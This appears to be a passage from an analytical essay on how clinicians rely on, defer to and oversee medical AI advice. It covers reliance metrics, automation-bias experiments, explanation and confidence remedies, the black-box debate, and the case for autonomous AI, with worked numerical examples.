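In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way of measuring reliance that von Felten and colleagues also use. The clinician records a first judgement, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. When the first judgement and the advice differ, she can switch or hold, and either may be correct. Here are the four outcomes for one invented clinician working through the 260 disagreements:

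| First judgement and advice | She switches to the AI's answer | She holds to her own |
|---|---|---|
| She is wrong, AI is right (180) | Correct AI reliance: 110 | Incorrect self-reliance: 70 |
| She is right, AI is wrong (80) | Over-reliance: 20 | Correct self-reliance: 60 |

Incorrect self-reliance is another term for under-reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often the clinician switches to the AI's answer when her initial answer is wrong and the AI is right, here 110 of 180 cases, or 61 percent. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her initial answer when it is right and the AI is wrong, here 60 of 80 cases, or 75 percent.

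A clinician who always knew which answer to believe would score 100 percent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. As with sensitivity and specificity, neither figure is very useful alone, because someone who always followed the AI would score 100 percent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

A clinician shows judgement by switching more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. This one switches in 61 percent of the 180 disagreements where the AI is right and 25 percent of the 80 where it is wrong. Suppose a colleague with the same first judgements tosses a coin at every disagreement, and so switches in 90 of the 180 cases and 40 of the 80. Both clinicians switch 130 times and match the AI in 870 cases, but the first is right in 890 cases and the coin-tosser in 850. A hospital that tracked only agreement,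 or only how often its staff changed their minds, would miss this difference.

Much of the research has had this weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, and 22 of 729 search results met all its criteria. Twenty of those papers tested novices, so even the better-designed work provides little evidence about doctors.

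A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. Because the AI is right in most of the disagreements, anything that makes the clinician switch to its answer more often will improve her results, even if she is no better at spotting its errors. If she switched ten percentage points more often both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, she would correct 18 more errors and introduce 8 new ones.

### Experiments with wrong advice

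Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, produces over-reliance. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

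In ordinary work the AI's answer is often on the screen before the clinician has formed a view, so there is no first judgement to compare with the final one. Experimenters get round this by planting errors in the advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known example, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and used the standard scale to rate how suspicious each one looked. The radiologists also saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

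Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the experimenters measured them against the readers' performance with correct advice rather than with no advice. Some readers would have rated the mammogram wrongly without any help. The run of ten correct answers also encouraged readers to trust the system more than they should have, since it was wrong in nearly a third of the later cases.

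More recent trials have tested language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

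The physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the second group did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered their scores by about 28 points on each case where it appeared. That is a large effect, given that reading the advice was optional. However, the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better with no advice than with advice that was wrong half the time.

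In an experiment by Kücking and colleagues, 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds for maceration, a softening of the skin caused by moisture. Correct AI recommendations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten, according to Tajima (2026) in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would then be right ten times in eleven. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that wrong recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline.

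The same review notes that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The second point is especially worrying with language models. A doctor can recheck a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a fluent argument for a rare diagnosis may take as long as working out the diagnosis herself.

### Clinicians who reject good advice

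In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) argue that the opposite error is more common. They pooled six studies in which more than 300 clinicians read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and images from inside the gut. Each clinician recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. In most of the studies, the AI was simulated and was right about 80 percent of the time.

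Clinicians changed their answer 28 percent of the time when the AI's advice contradicted it. That alone doesn't prove under-reliance. In two of the six settings the AI was less accurate than the average reader, so keeping the original answer was often right.

Separating the cases by whether the clinician or the AI was right gives better evidence. Clinicians who began with a wrong diagnosis and received correct advice kept their diagnosis nearly twice as often as they corrected it, a relative AI reliance of roughly a third. Those who began with a correct diagnosis and received wrong advice kept their diagnosis about five times as often as they changed it, a relative self-reliance of more than 80 percent. These conversions are approximate because the pooled figures differ slightly between the paper's text and its table.

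How often clinicians switched to the AI's answer varied widely between settings. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans switched in only 13 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays switched in 44 percent, and their accuracy rose by about nine points, even though the AI was less accurate than they were. The specialists must have been fairly good at choosing when to follow it, although the test was very small, with only 12 images each.

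Cabitza and colleagues also report an overall "appropriate reliance" of 28 percent, which they class as poor. They calculate it over all cases, including those where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start, and count an agreed case as a success only if the clinician's confidence moved in the right direction. In the 1,000-case table, a clinician who resolved all 260 disagreements correctly would score 26 percent if her confidence never changed. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, call the result "well below chance", but 50 percent is not the chance level on this measure.

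One possible reason for keeping a wrong answer is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err, but Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. Both findings can be true if people initially favour an algorithm and turn against it after its first visible mistake.

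Another possible reason is that people give too little weight to advice from anyone. Cabitza and colleagues prefer this explanation and call the tendency self-anchoring bias. Their studies had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot rule out aversion to algorithms. A hospital would need to know which explanation applies, because evidence of the program's good record might win over a doctor who distrusts machines, but a doctor who discounts every adviser would also discount a colleague's second opinion.

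Under-reliance is harder to establish when a study does not record the clinician's judgement before they see the AI's answer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians who could consult a language model and 74 percent for those who could not. However, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have rejected good answers, or they may not have asked the questions that would have produced them.

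### Remedies

A good remedy would make clinicians follow correct advice more often without making them follow wrong advice more often. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to influence reliance improved it in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

Many designers hope that explanations, such as a highlighted area on a scan or a paragraph of reasons, will help people judge when to follow an AI system's advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. People followed the advice more when it was explained, with no sign that they could better tell when it was wrong. The tradeoff was clearer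 in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations without them, but lower relative self-reliance.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they were shown predictions from a systematically biased model. Standard explanations of the predictions did not prevent this.

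Explanations can lead people to rely too much on an AI system because, according to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without examining whether it is accurate or coherent. Poor explanations can also lead people to rely on the system too little. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which incoherent or irrelevant explanations led people to reject correct advice.

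Explanations seem to help when they make checking an answer easier than simply accepting it, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found and Bjelogrlic and colleagues also note. An arrow pointing to a bleed on a retinal photograph meets that condition. But an arrow can't help when the program wrongly clears a photograph, because there is nothing for it to point at, and these are the errors that could lead to a patient losing her sight.

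A confidence score is a simpler signal. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles, then advice that was right on half of them and labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it rose by only 2. People tended to accept wrong advice labelled high confidence and reject correct advice labelled low confidence.

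The 20-point gain is close to the most that such a signal could achieve, because a label that is high for every right answer and low for every wrong one almost reveals the solution, and no real system can provide such a label. Even with a good confidence score, about one in ten answers marked 90 percent certain will be wrong. The score can't identify which ones, and a clinician who has learned to trust high scores will probably follow the wrong answers too. Confidence scores are still useful if they lead clinicians to check the doubtful cases, but a hospital would have to test them on its own patients first.

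Telling people a system's overall accuracy has less effect on how often they agree with it than one might expect. Tajima cites experiments by Yin and colleagues in which members of the public used a model to predict speed-dating outcomes. Raising the model's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 percent raised their agreement with it from about 75 to 82 percent.

Training has not solved the problem either, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken the course. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show how much the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done much worse.

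The remaining remedy is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice. The clinicians studied by Cabitza and colleagues worked this way, and they seldom switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one or from a wrong one to a correct one. Dratsch's readers, who saw the suggestions as they read, relied on them far too much. The tasks and readers differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that requiring a first judgement may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

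Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. Suppose the rule made the clinician in the 1,000-case table ten percentage points less likely to switch in either kind of disagreement. She would avoid 8 cases of over-reliance but add 18 of under-reliance. The rule would help her if the AI were less accurate than she is, or if the errors it prevented were much more serious than those it caused. Following the rule also takes time, which is a drawback when the software's main benefit is a lighter workload, as it was in the Swedish mammography trial.

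Changing the software may work better than changing the clinician. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 members of the public decide, with help from an AI program, whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants were worse at judging when to rely on a version trained on data with too many dengue cases than on one trained on balanced data. This was a small online experiment, but it suggests that reliance depends on the kind of errors a system makes as well as how often it makes them.

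### Whether appropriate reliance can be a duty

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. This is little help as an instruction, because clinicians can't always tell which outputs are wrong, and a clinician who could would hardly need the system. Nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do, so a clinician who follows a bad recommendation or rejects a good one has not necessarily failed in a duty.

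Surgeons already have a duty to operate with proper care, and a patient's death does not by itself show that the surgeon breached that duty. A clinician who uses an AI system could likewise have a duty to check its output as far as she reasonably can, and to check more carefully when a mistake would be serious.

One objection is that a duty to check the AI's outputs may achieve nothing. If a clinician's checking does not separate right outputs from wrong ones, she could check conscientiously and still do no better than the coin-tosser. This is a good objection, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that it applies to many clinicians, so somebody has to find out whether the checking works. One clinician can't easily do that from her own cases, because she often never learns whether she or the AI was right. A hospital could do it by giving its staff past cases with known answers,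 including some with wrong AI advice, and then calculating the two ratios.

Clinicians may also be able to recognise the kind of case in which a system fails, even if they can't recognise the individual failures. Suppose that 60 of the 260 disagreements in the table involve blurred photographs, and that the AI is right in 10 of those and the doctor in 50. In the other 200, the AI is right in 170 and the doctor in 30. The doctor can't tell which of the AI's readings of blurred photographs are wrong, but if she keeps her own view on those photographs and follows the AI on the rest, she will be right in 940 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 890 for the clinician who decided each disagreement on its merits.

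It seems reasonable to expect a doctor to follow a rule like that if someone has told her about the blurred photographs. The hospital and the manufacturer can discover such patterns far more easily than she can, so they bear much of the duty.

Sometimes nobody knows of any such pattern. Tajima gives a formula for the error rate of a clinician who is equally likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. If R is the probability that she follows it, A is its accuracy and p is her own accuracy, then:

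error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

The coin-tosser's error rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 15 percent, which matches the 850 correct answers out of 1,000. As R increases, the error rate falls steadily if the AI is more accurate than the clinician and rises steadily if it is less accurate, so she would make the fewest errors by always following the AI in the first case and never following it in the second. Telling this clinician to use her judgement at each disagreement would only add errors. She needs to decide whether to follow the system as a general rule.

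## Deference: whether a clinician should follow a more accurate system

A clinician defers to an AI system when she adopts its answer in place of her own because she judges it the better source. She is then treating the system as an epistemic authority, a source whose answer to some question she has reason to believe over her own. Doctors already treat laboratories and pathologists this way. The argument for doing the same with an accurate program is short:

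1. A clinician ought to act on the best information available.
2. On this question, the system is more accurate than she is.
3. Therefore, when the two disagree, she ought to adopt the system's answer.

The first premise is hard to reject outright. Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers on the Use of AI Tools*, argue that it would at least be unethical for clinicians to prefer information they know comes from a less accurate source.

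In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier, the clinician and the AI disagree 260 times. The AI is right in 180 of those disagreements, or 69 percent, and the clinician is right in the other 80. Always deferring would make her give up a correct answer in those 80 cases. It is still the better policy, because she would be right in 900 cases overall, ten more than when she settled each disagreement on its merits.

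Losing those 80 correct answers does not by itself count against deference. Suppose one drug works for 69 percent of patients, another works only for the remaining 31 percent, and nobody can tell beforehand which patient needs which. A doctor who prescribes the first drug has chosen well, even for patients it doesn't help. To reject the argument for deference, the clinician needs a way to tell the 80 cases from the 180, or a reason not to act on the answer that is more likely to be right.

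### Whether the system is more accurate for this patient

The second premise is about one clinician and one patient, but published figures are averages over many of each. Mishra's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, discusses a 2019 analysis that pooled 25 studies of medical image readers. On average, the programs had a sensitivity of 88.6 percent and the human readers 79.4 percent. When the analysts compared only the best program and the best human result from each study, the figures were 87 and 86.4 percent. Programs have improved since then, but a lead over the average reader is still weak evidence of a lead over an excellent one. The patient may also differ from those in the tests. Mishra gives the example of a physician who uses a program on older patients without knowing it was designed for children.

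The clinician may also know something that the system does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula with a very good record predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because it takes no account of the broken leg. Similarly, the program at the eye clinic might flag a bleed on a photograph of a patient who mentions that a cricket ball hit him in the eye yesterday. The program had only the photograph, so the doctor has good reason to attribute the bleed to the ball rather than to the patient's diabetes. A clinician interviewed by Partridge and colleagues listed what an image of a mole leaves out, including how long it has been there, whether it comes and goes, how it feels to the touch and whether it itches.

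However, the program lacks some fact about almost every patient, and few of these facts are as decisive as a broken leg. Meehl himself, with Dawes and Faust, warned in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the program improves a clinician's results only if she is right more than half the time when she does it. The clinician in the earlier example was right in only 60 of the 130 disagreements where she kept her own answer, so she would have done better by always deferring.

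Mishra suggests that the clinician first form a view using only the information the program also has, then compare that view with the program's answer, and only then add whatever else she knows. At the eye clinic, the doctor would judge the photograph before considering the cricket ball. She would then know whether she and the program had read the photograph differently or whether her only reason for overruling it was the ball.

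How sure she is should also matter. Mishra considers Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the question is yes-or-no, the AI is equally accurate whether or not the patient has the disease, and its errors are independent of the clinician's. If A is the AI's accuracy and c is the clinician's probability that her own answer is right, then when they disagree:

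chance that the AI is right = A × (1 − c) ÷ [A × (1 − c) + (1 − A) × c]

If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a clinician who disagrees with it is 80 percent sure of her answer, the probability that the AI is right is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69 percent, the same share as in the 260 disagreements. If she is 95 percent sure, that probability falls to 32 percent and she should keep her answer. They are equally likely to be right when her confidence equals the AI's accuracy. So a clinician who is usually less accurate than the AI can still be right to overrule it in the cases she finds clearest.

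Mishra objects that the rule doesn't account for the clinician's accuracy. Three clinicians with accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 percent who are equally sure about a patient would all get the same instruction, although the weakest has much more reason to defer. The objection would no longer apply if each clinician's confidence matched her record, so that she was right in 95 percent of the cases where she felt 95 percent sure, because the weaker clinician would seldom feel so sure. But many people are more confident than their record justifies, and a clinician who doesn't know whether she is one of them can't safely use the rule. A hospital that tests its staff on past cases could find out who is overconfident by also asking how sure they are of each answer.

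Whether to follow the clinician or the AI doesn't depend on their errors being independent. In the 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 100 more than the clinician, and on yes-or-no questions that whole difference must come from their disagreements. In the earlier variant with 60 shared errors, the AI is right in 140 of the 180 disagreements, or 78 percent. A larger overlap in their errors therefore strengthens the case for deferring to the AI when they disagree. When a patient's symptoms have a dozen possible causes, however, both may be wrong, and the best response to a disagreement may be to look for a third diagnosis.

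### Acting on the likelier answer

Acting on the system's answer may not be best, even if that answer is more likely to be true. Suppose the program clears a photograph on which the doctor thinks she sees a bleed, and the chance that she is right is 31 percent. She should still refer the patient, even if she accepts that the program is probably right, because a needless appointment does far less harm than lost sight. A dermatologist in the melanoma interviews would likewise cut out a mole that still looked suspicious even if the AI classified it as benign. Others hoped that a second opinion from AI would spare patients unnecessary surgery, but it can't do that if clinicians follow it only when it flags a mole as suspicious.

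Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a physician may be fully justified in believing an algorithm's result without being justified in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups put safety first and both can accept the prediction, so deferring to the algorithm about the risk doesn't settle how to treat the baby.

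The argument also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors dispute many diagnoses, and in some cases whether the illness exists. If experts can't agree on a reference standard, nobody can show that the system is more accurate than the clinician, only that it agrees more often with one school of thought. The same problem arises when the choice depends on what a patient values. So the argument is strongest for a question like whether a photograph shows diabetic eye disease, and much weaker for one like what to do about a frail man's back pain.

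### Systems whose reasoning nobody can follow

Many of the most accurate systems are "black boxes". People can see the inputs and outputs, but the calculation between them involves too many quantities for anyone to follow. The most contested part of this debate has been whether a clinician may defer to a system that nobody can explain.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come before explanation, because doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. London also argued that persuasive explanations have done great harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. He called a blanket preference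 for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because patients would suffer from diseases that a more accurate system would have found.

A well-known pneumonia model is a hard case for both sides of the debate over deference. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how a neural network, whose workings are hard to inspect, predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives. But a simpler model trained on the same records had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, and the network had presumably learned the same. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose rules they could read and correct.

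London replied that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that it would be a mistake to use that prediction to decide who needs care. He proposed testing each system on the exact task it will perform and forbidding other uses. That proposal is sound, and such testing would also have caught the American algorithm that measured need by cost. But somebody found the asthma rule because one of the models was readable. Testing accuracy on past patients would not have exposed the rule, since it made the predictions more accurate.

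Durán and Jongsma support London's side with computational reliabilism, an account of why belief in an opaque system's output can be justified. On this account, a person may believe a result if the process that produced it is reliable, that is, if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the system against known solutions and experimental data, testing whether its results survive changes in its assumptions, its record of success and failure in use, and the judgement of experts. None of this requires anyone to follow the calculation. Physicians are already responsible for their use of MRI scanners that they could not fully explain.

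Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could do better. Usually, a second program describes what the first one did, for example by shading the parts of a scan that influenced the result. The clinician then needs a reason to believe that the shading accurately shows what influenced the first program's result, and the second program may be just as opaque. They still count transparency as one useful sign of reliability among others, but they object to treating it as a requirement that could replace evidence of performance.

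Grote and Berens are less confident that a clinician can defer responsibly on these terms. They argue, in a passage reproduced in Econsalut's *Trade-offs in algorithmic clinical decision making* (2020), that uncertainty about these algorithms makes clinicians risk-averse, which may lead to poorer diagnosis. They also argue that deferring exposes patients to health risks and blurs who is accountable. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) want interpretability to rank alongside empirical testing, partly because it makes biases easier to find and reduce. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

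The two sides are partly talking about different uses of an explanation. One is to help a clinician notice that the answer for a particular patient is wrong. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made people follow advice more without making them better at spotting errors. The other is to help developers and hospitals find a fault that affects a whole group of patients, and the pneumonia case is good evidence that explanations can do this. A hospital could reasonably require someone to investigate what drives a system's answers before it goes into use, and still let clinicians defer to it without an explanation for each patient.

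Bjerring and Busch raised a different objection in 2021. They accept that practitioners would have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with AI systems that outperform them. A prima facie obligation holds unless something more important outweighs it. But they worry that following these systems would conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together. A doctor who can't explain why the system recommends a treatment has little information to give the patient for that decision.

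Durán and Jongsma answer critics of this kind by separating opacity from lack of choice. A system that offers one treatment, chosen for its effect on survival, serves a patient poorly if he cares more about avoiding suffering than about living longer, and it would serve him just as poorly if everyone could follow the calculation. They propose that systems rank several suitable treatments and that the doctor or the system add the risks and side effects of each. The doctor then has to explain what the treatments would mean for this patient, which she can do without explaining the algorithm. This answer works well for choosing a treatment but is less satisfying for a patient who doubts the diagnosis and wants to know whether the system overlooked something about him.

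### Disagreeing with a program and with a colleague

A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask what he saw. If she took a spot for a bleed and he says it is dust on the lens, they can look again. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the argument that two equally experienced physicians can find each other's errors and blind spots in this way, whereas an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning. That is true of a program that returns only "disease" or "no disease". A language model will answer follow-up questions, but its answers come from the same system and may be fluent but wrong. The doctor can still use them to find things to check for herself, much as she would use her colleague's remark about the lens.

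Philosophers have debated how epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question, should respond when they disagree. On the equal-weight view, each should move halfway toward the other, so if one doctor puts the chance of disease at 30 percent and her peer puts it at 70, both should settle on 50. On the steadfast view, a person can rationally keep her opinion. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of working with AI, in which a hospital might add the probabilities that the clinician and the algorithm give to each diagnosis and rescale the totals. This gives them equal weight, which is hard to defend if one is known to be more accurate. Mishra notes that philosophers have generally found disagreement with an epistemic superior unproblematic, because one should simply defer. But it is hard for a doctor to know which kind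 of disagreement she is in, since a program may be more accurate than she is on sharp photographs and less accurate on blurred ones.

The physician may not have to choose between her own opinion and the system's. *The Deception of Certainty* questions how often she will face a contradiction that she can't resolve by other means. At the eye clinic, she could often order a more detailed scan, which would be better evidence than either opinion.

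Kempt and Nagel proposed a rule in 2022 for using AI as a second opinion. A physician goes ahead if the AI's output matches her own judgment and asks another physician if it doesn't. This way she doesn't have to decide how much weight the AI deserves, and the decision stays with people who can question each other.

Whether having a second physician settle disagreements beats deferring to the AI depends on how accurate he is and how many of the first physician's errors he shares. Suppose he is also right in 80 percent of cases, and his errors are independent of both hers and the AI's. He will side with the AI in 144 of the 180 disagreements where it is right, and with her in 64 of the 80 where she is right. The clinic will then be right in 928 of 1,000 cases, against 900 if it simply defers to the AI. But doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. If he is just as accurate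 overall but gets half of her wrong cases wrong too, he will side with the AI in only 90 of the 180 and with her in 70 of the 80. The clinic will then be right in 880 cases, 20 fewer than if it had followed the AI.

The rule would require 260 extra readings for every 1,000 patients. A large hospital might manage that, but a small-town clinic with one doctor would have to send photographs elsewhere. The rule also would not catch the 20 cases in which the first physician and the AI agree on the wrong answer. It suits decisions where errors are serious and a second physician is easy to reach. The second physician should give an opinion before learning what the first physician and the AI concluded, to avoid simply repeating one of their answers.

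### How melanoma clinicians see the obligation

Partridge and colleagues interviewed 17 dermatologists, 6 general practitioners and 7 melanographers (technicians who photograph skin and screen it for suspicious marks). Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 of the 30 had used imaging technology with AI tools, in research or in practice. They described four roles for AI: one tool among many, a check after the clinician had decided, a second opinion when the clinician was still unsure, and an expert guide that the clinician consulted before deciding.

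Partridge and colleagues reason that if a clinic treats the AI as the expert, a clinician will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice or recommending the opposite. This is their own conclusion, and they do not report any clinician saying that they had a duty to follow an expert guide. An AI treated as a check or a second opinion is easier to overrule, which may be one reason many of the interviewees preferred those roles. The interviewees also doubted that the tools were accurate enough to follow without independent judgement, and believed that clinicians must answer for the decision in any case.

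If a clinician knows that an AI system is more accurate than she is on the question at hand, calling it a second opinion does not weaken her reason to believe it. Partridge and colleagues recognise this, and say that a clinician's freedom to overrule the AI becomes ethically precarious once it is known to be more accurate than the clinician. They add that AI systems typically do much better in experiments than in real clinics, so she may seldom know that a system is more accurate.

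Many of the experienced clinicians used AI mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. One melanographer described it as "a reassuring little friend in clinic". Confirmation may make a clinician more confident. Some interviewees also said that an unexpected flag made them look again. But if a clinician dismisses the AI whenever it disagrees with her, it can't correct any of her mistakes. She would still be right in 800 of the 1,000 cases, and she would feel more confident about the 20 errors that the AI shares.

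Inexperienced clinicians were more inclined to treat AI as a guide, and several of their seniors thought this dangerous. One dermatologist had first expected the tools to help beginners and matter little to experts, then came to believe the opposite, because knowing when to ignore the AI takes experience. Yet a beginner who is right in 700 of 1,000 cases would get 200 more right by always following an AI that is right in 900, even if she never noticed one of its errors. Telling her not to follow the AI gives better results today only if it is less accurate in the clinic than she is. One general practitioner with years of experience of such tools said that GPs in his or her research were finding melanomas smaller and earlier than the AI did. Those GPs were skilled, so a clinic would also need to compare the AI with its beginners.

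## Oversight: whether a clinician's check improves on AI alone

A clinic that doesn't fully trust either the AI or the doctor can use both. Usually this is done with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve the AI's output before it takes effect.

In the 1,000 invented cases used earlier, the AI is wrong in 100, but the clinician would have judged 80 of those correctly by herself, leaving 20 that both get wrong. If she corrected those 80 errors and changed nothing else, the pair would be right in 980 cases, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for her alone. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues more generally that AI recognises patterns on a large scale, clinicians judge the whole patient in context, and together they can outperform either alone.

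The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians take this view. Advisory Board (2026) reports that both say AI must stay in a "supportive role". In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

### The argument for AI alone

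Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla reject this view in a JAMA article of August 2026. The opening paragraphs, reproduced on Khosla Ventures' page *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, contain the core of their argument:

1. In five cognitive tasks, AI already rivals or outperforms physicians, and its lead will probably grow.
2. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than humans and AI together.
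3. Therefore, in those tasks, AI alone will probably give better care than physicians who work with AI.

The five tasks are getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The article forecasts that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. In September, Emanuel (2026) and Baker-Butler restated the forecast, without the Khoslas as coauthors, under the firmer title *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*.

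Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the systems they cite for the first premise, including AMIE. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 percent for 20 internal medicine physicians on a subset of those cases. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. That trial involved real patients, but most of the evidence for the first premise comes from simulated or written cases, as the article acknowledges.

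The article attributes the second, more surprising premise partly to algorithm aversion, which it says about 75 percent of studies on the subject have found, most strongly among highly trained experts. The article also predicts that physicians will lose skill as they use AI more. It cites chess as a precedent, where an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005 and AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers by 2017.

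Emanuel and his co-authors also acknowledge that a few recent studies found physicians matched or beat AI, including at diagnosing one form of atrial fibrillation. They add that language models still behave unpredictably when researchers try to mislead them, and that robots can't deliver babies or perform colonoscopies by themselves. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) reports that they also exempt radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

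Two of the four stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the article's central claim plausible, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These financial interests are a reason to check how the four chose their evidence. They dismiss an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet their main support for the second premise is an analysis of experiments that are mostly older still. People's habits in using advice may change more slowly than software does, which would help justify using the older experiments, but those habits might also depend on the software.

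### The condition for a useful check

A review adds a right answer each time the clinician catches an AI error, and it loses one each time she overturns an answer that was correct. In the 1,000 cases, she can catch errors in the 80 disagreements where she is right, and she can overturn correct answers in the 180 where the AI is right. Let S be her relative self-reliance, the share of the 80 in which she keeps her own answer. Let R be her relative AI reliance, the share of the 180 in which she switches to the AI's answer. Her review improves on AI alone only if:

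80 × S > 180 × (1 − R)

Two invented clinicians with the same S can fall on opposite sides of this line.

| | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| First clinician (S = 0.7, R = 0.6) | 56 | 72 | 884 |
| Second clinician (S = 0.7, R = 0.8) | 56 | 36 | 920 |

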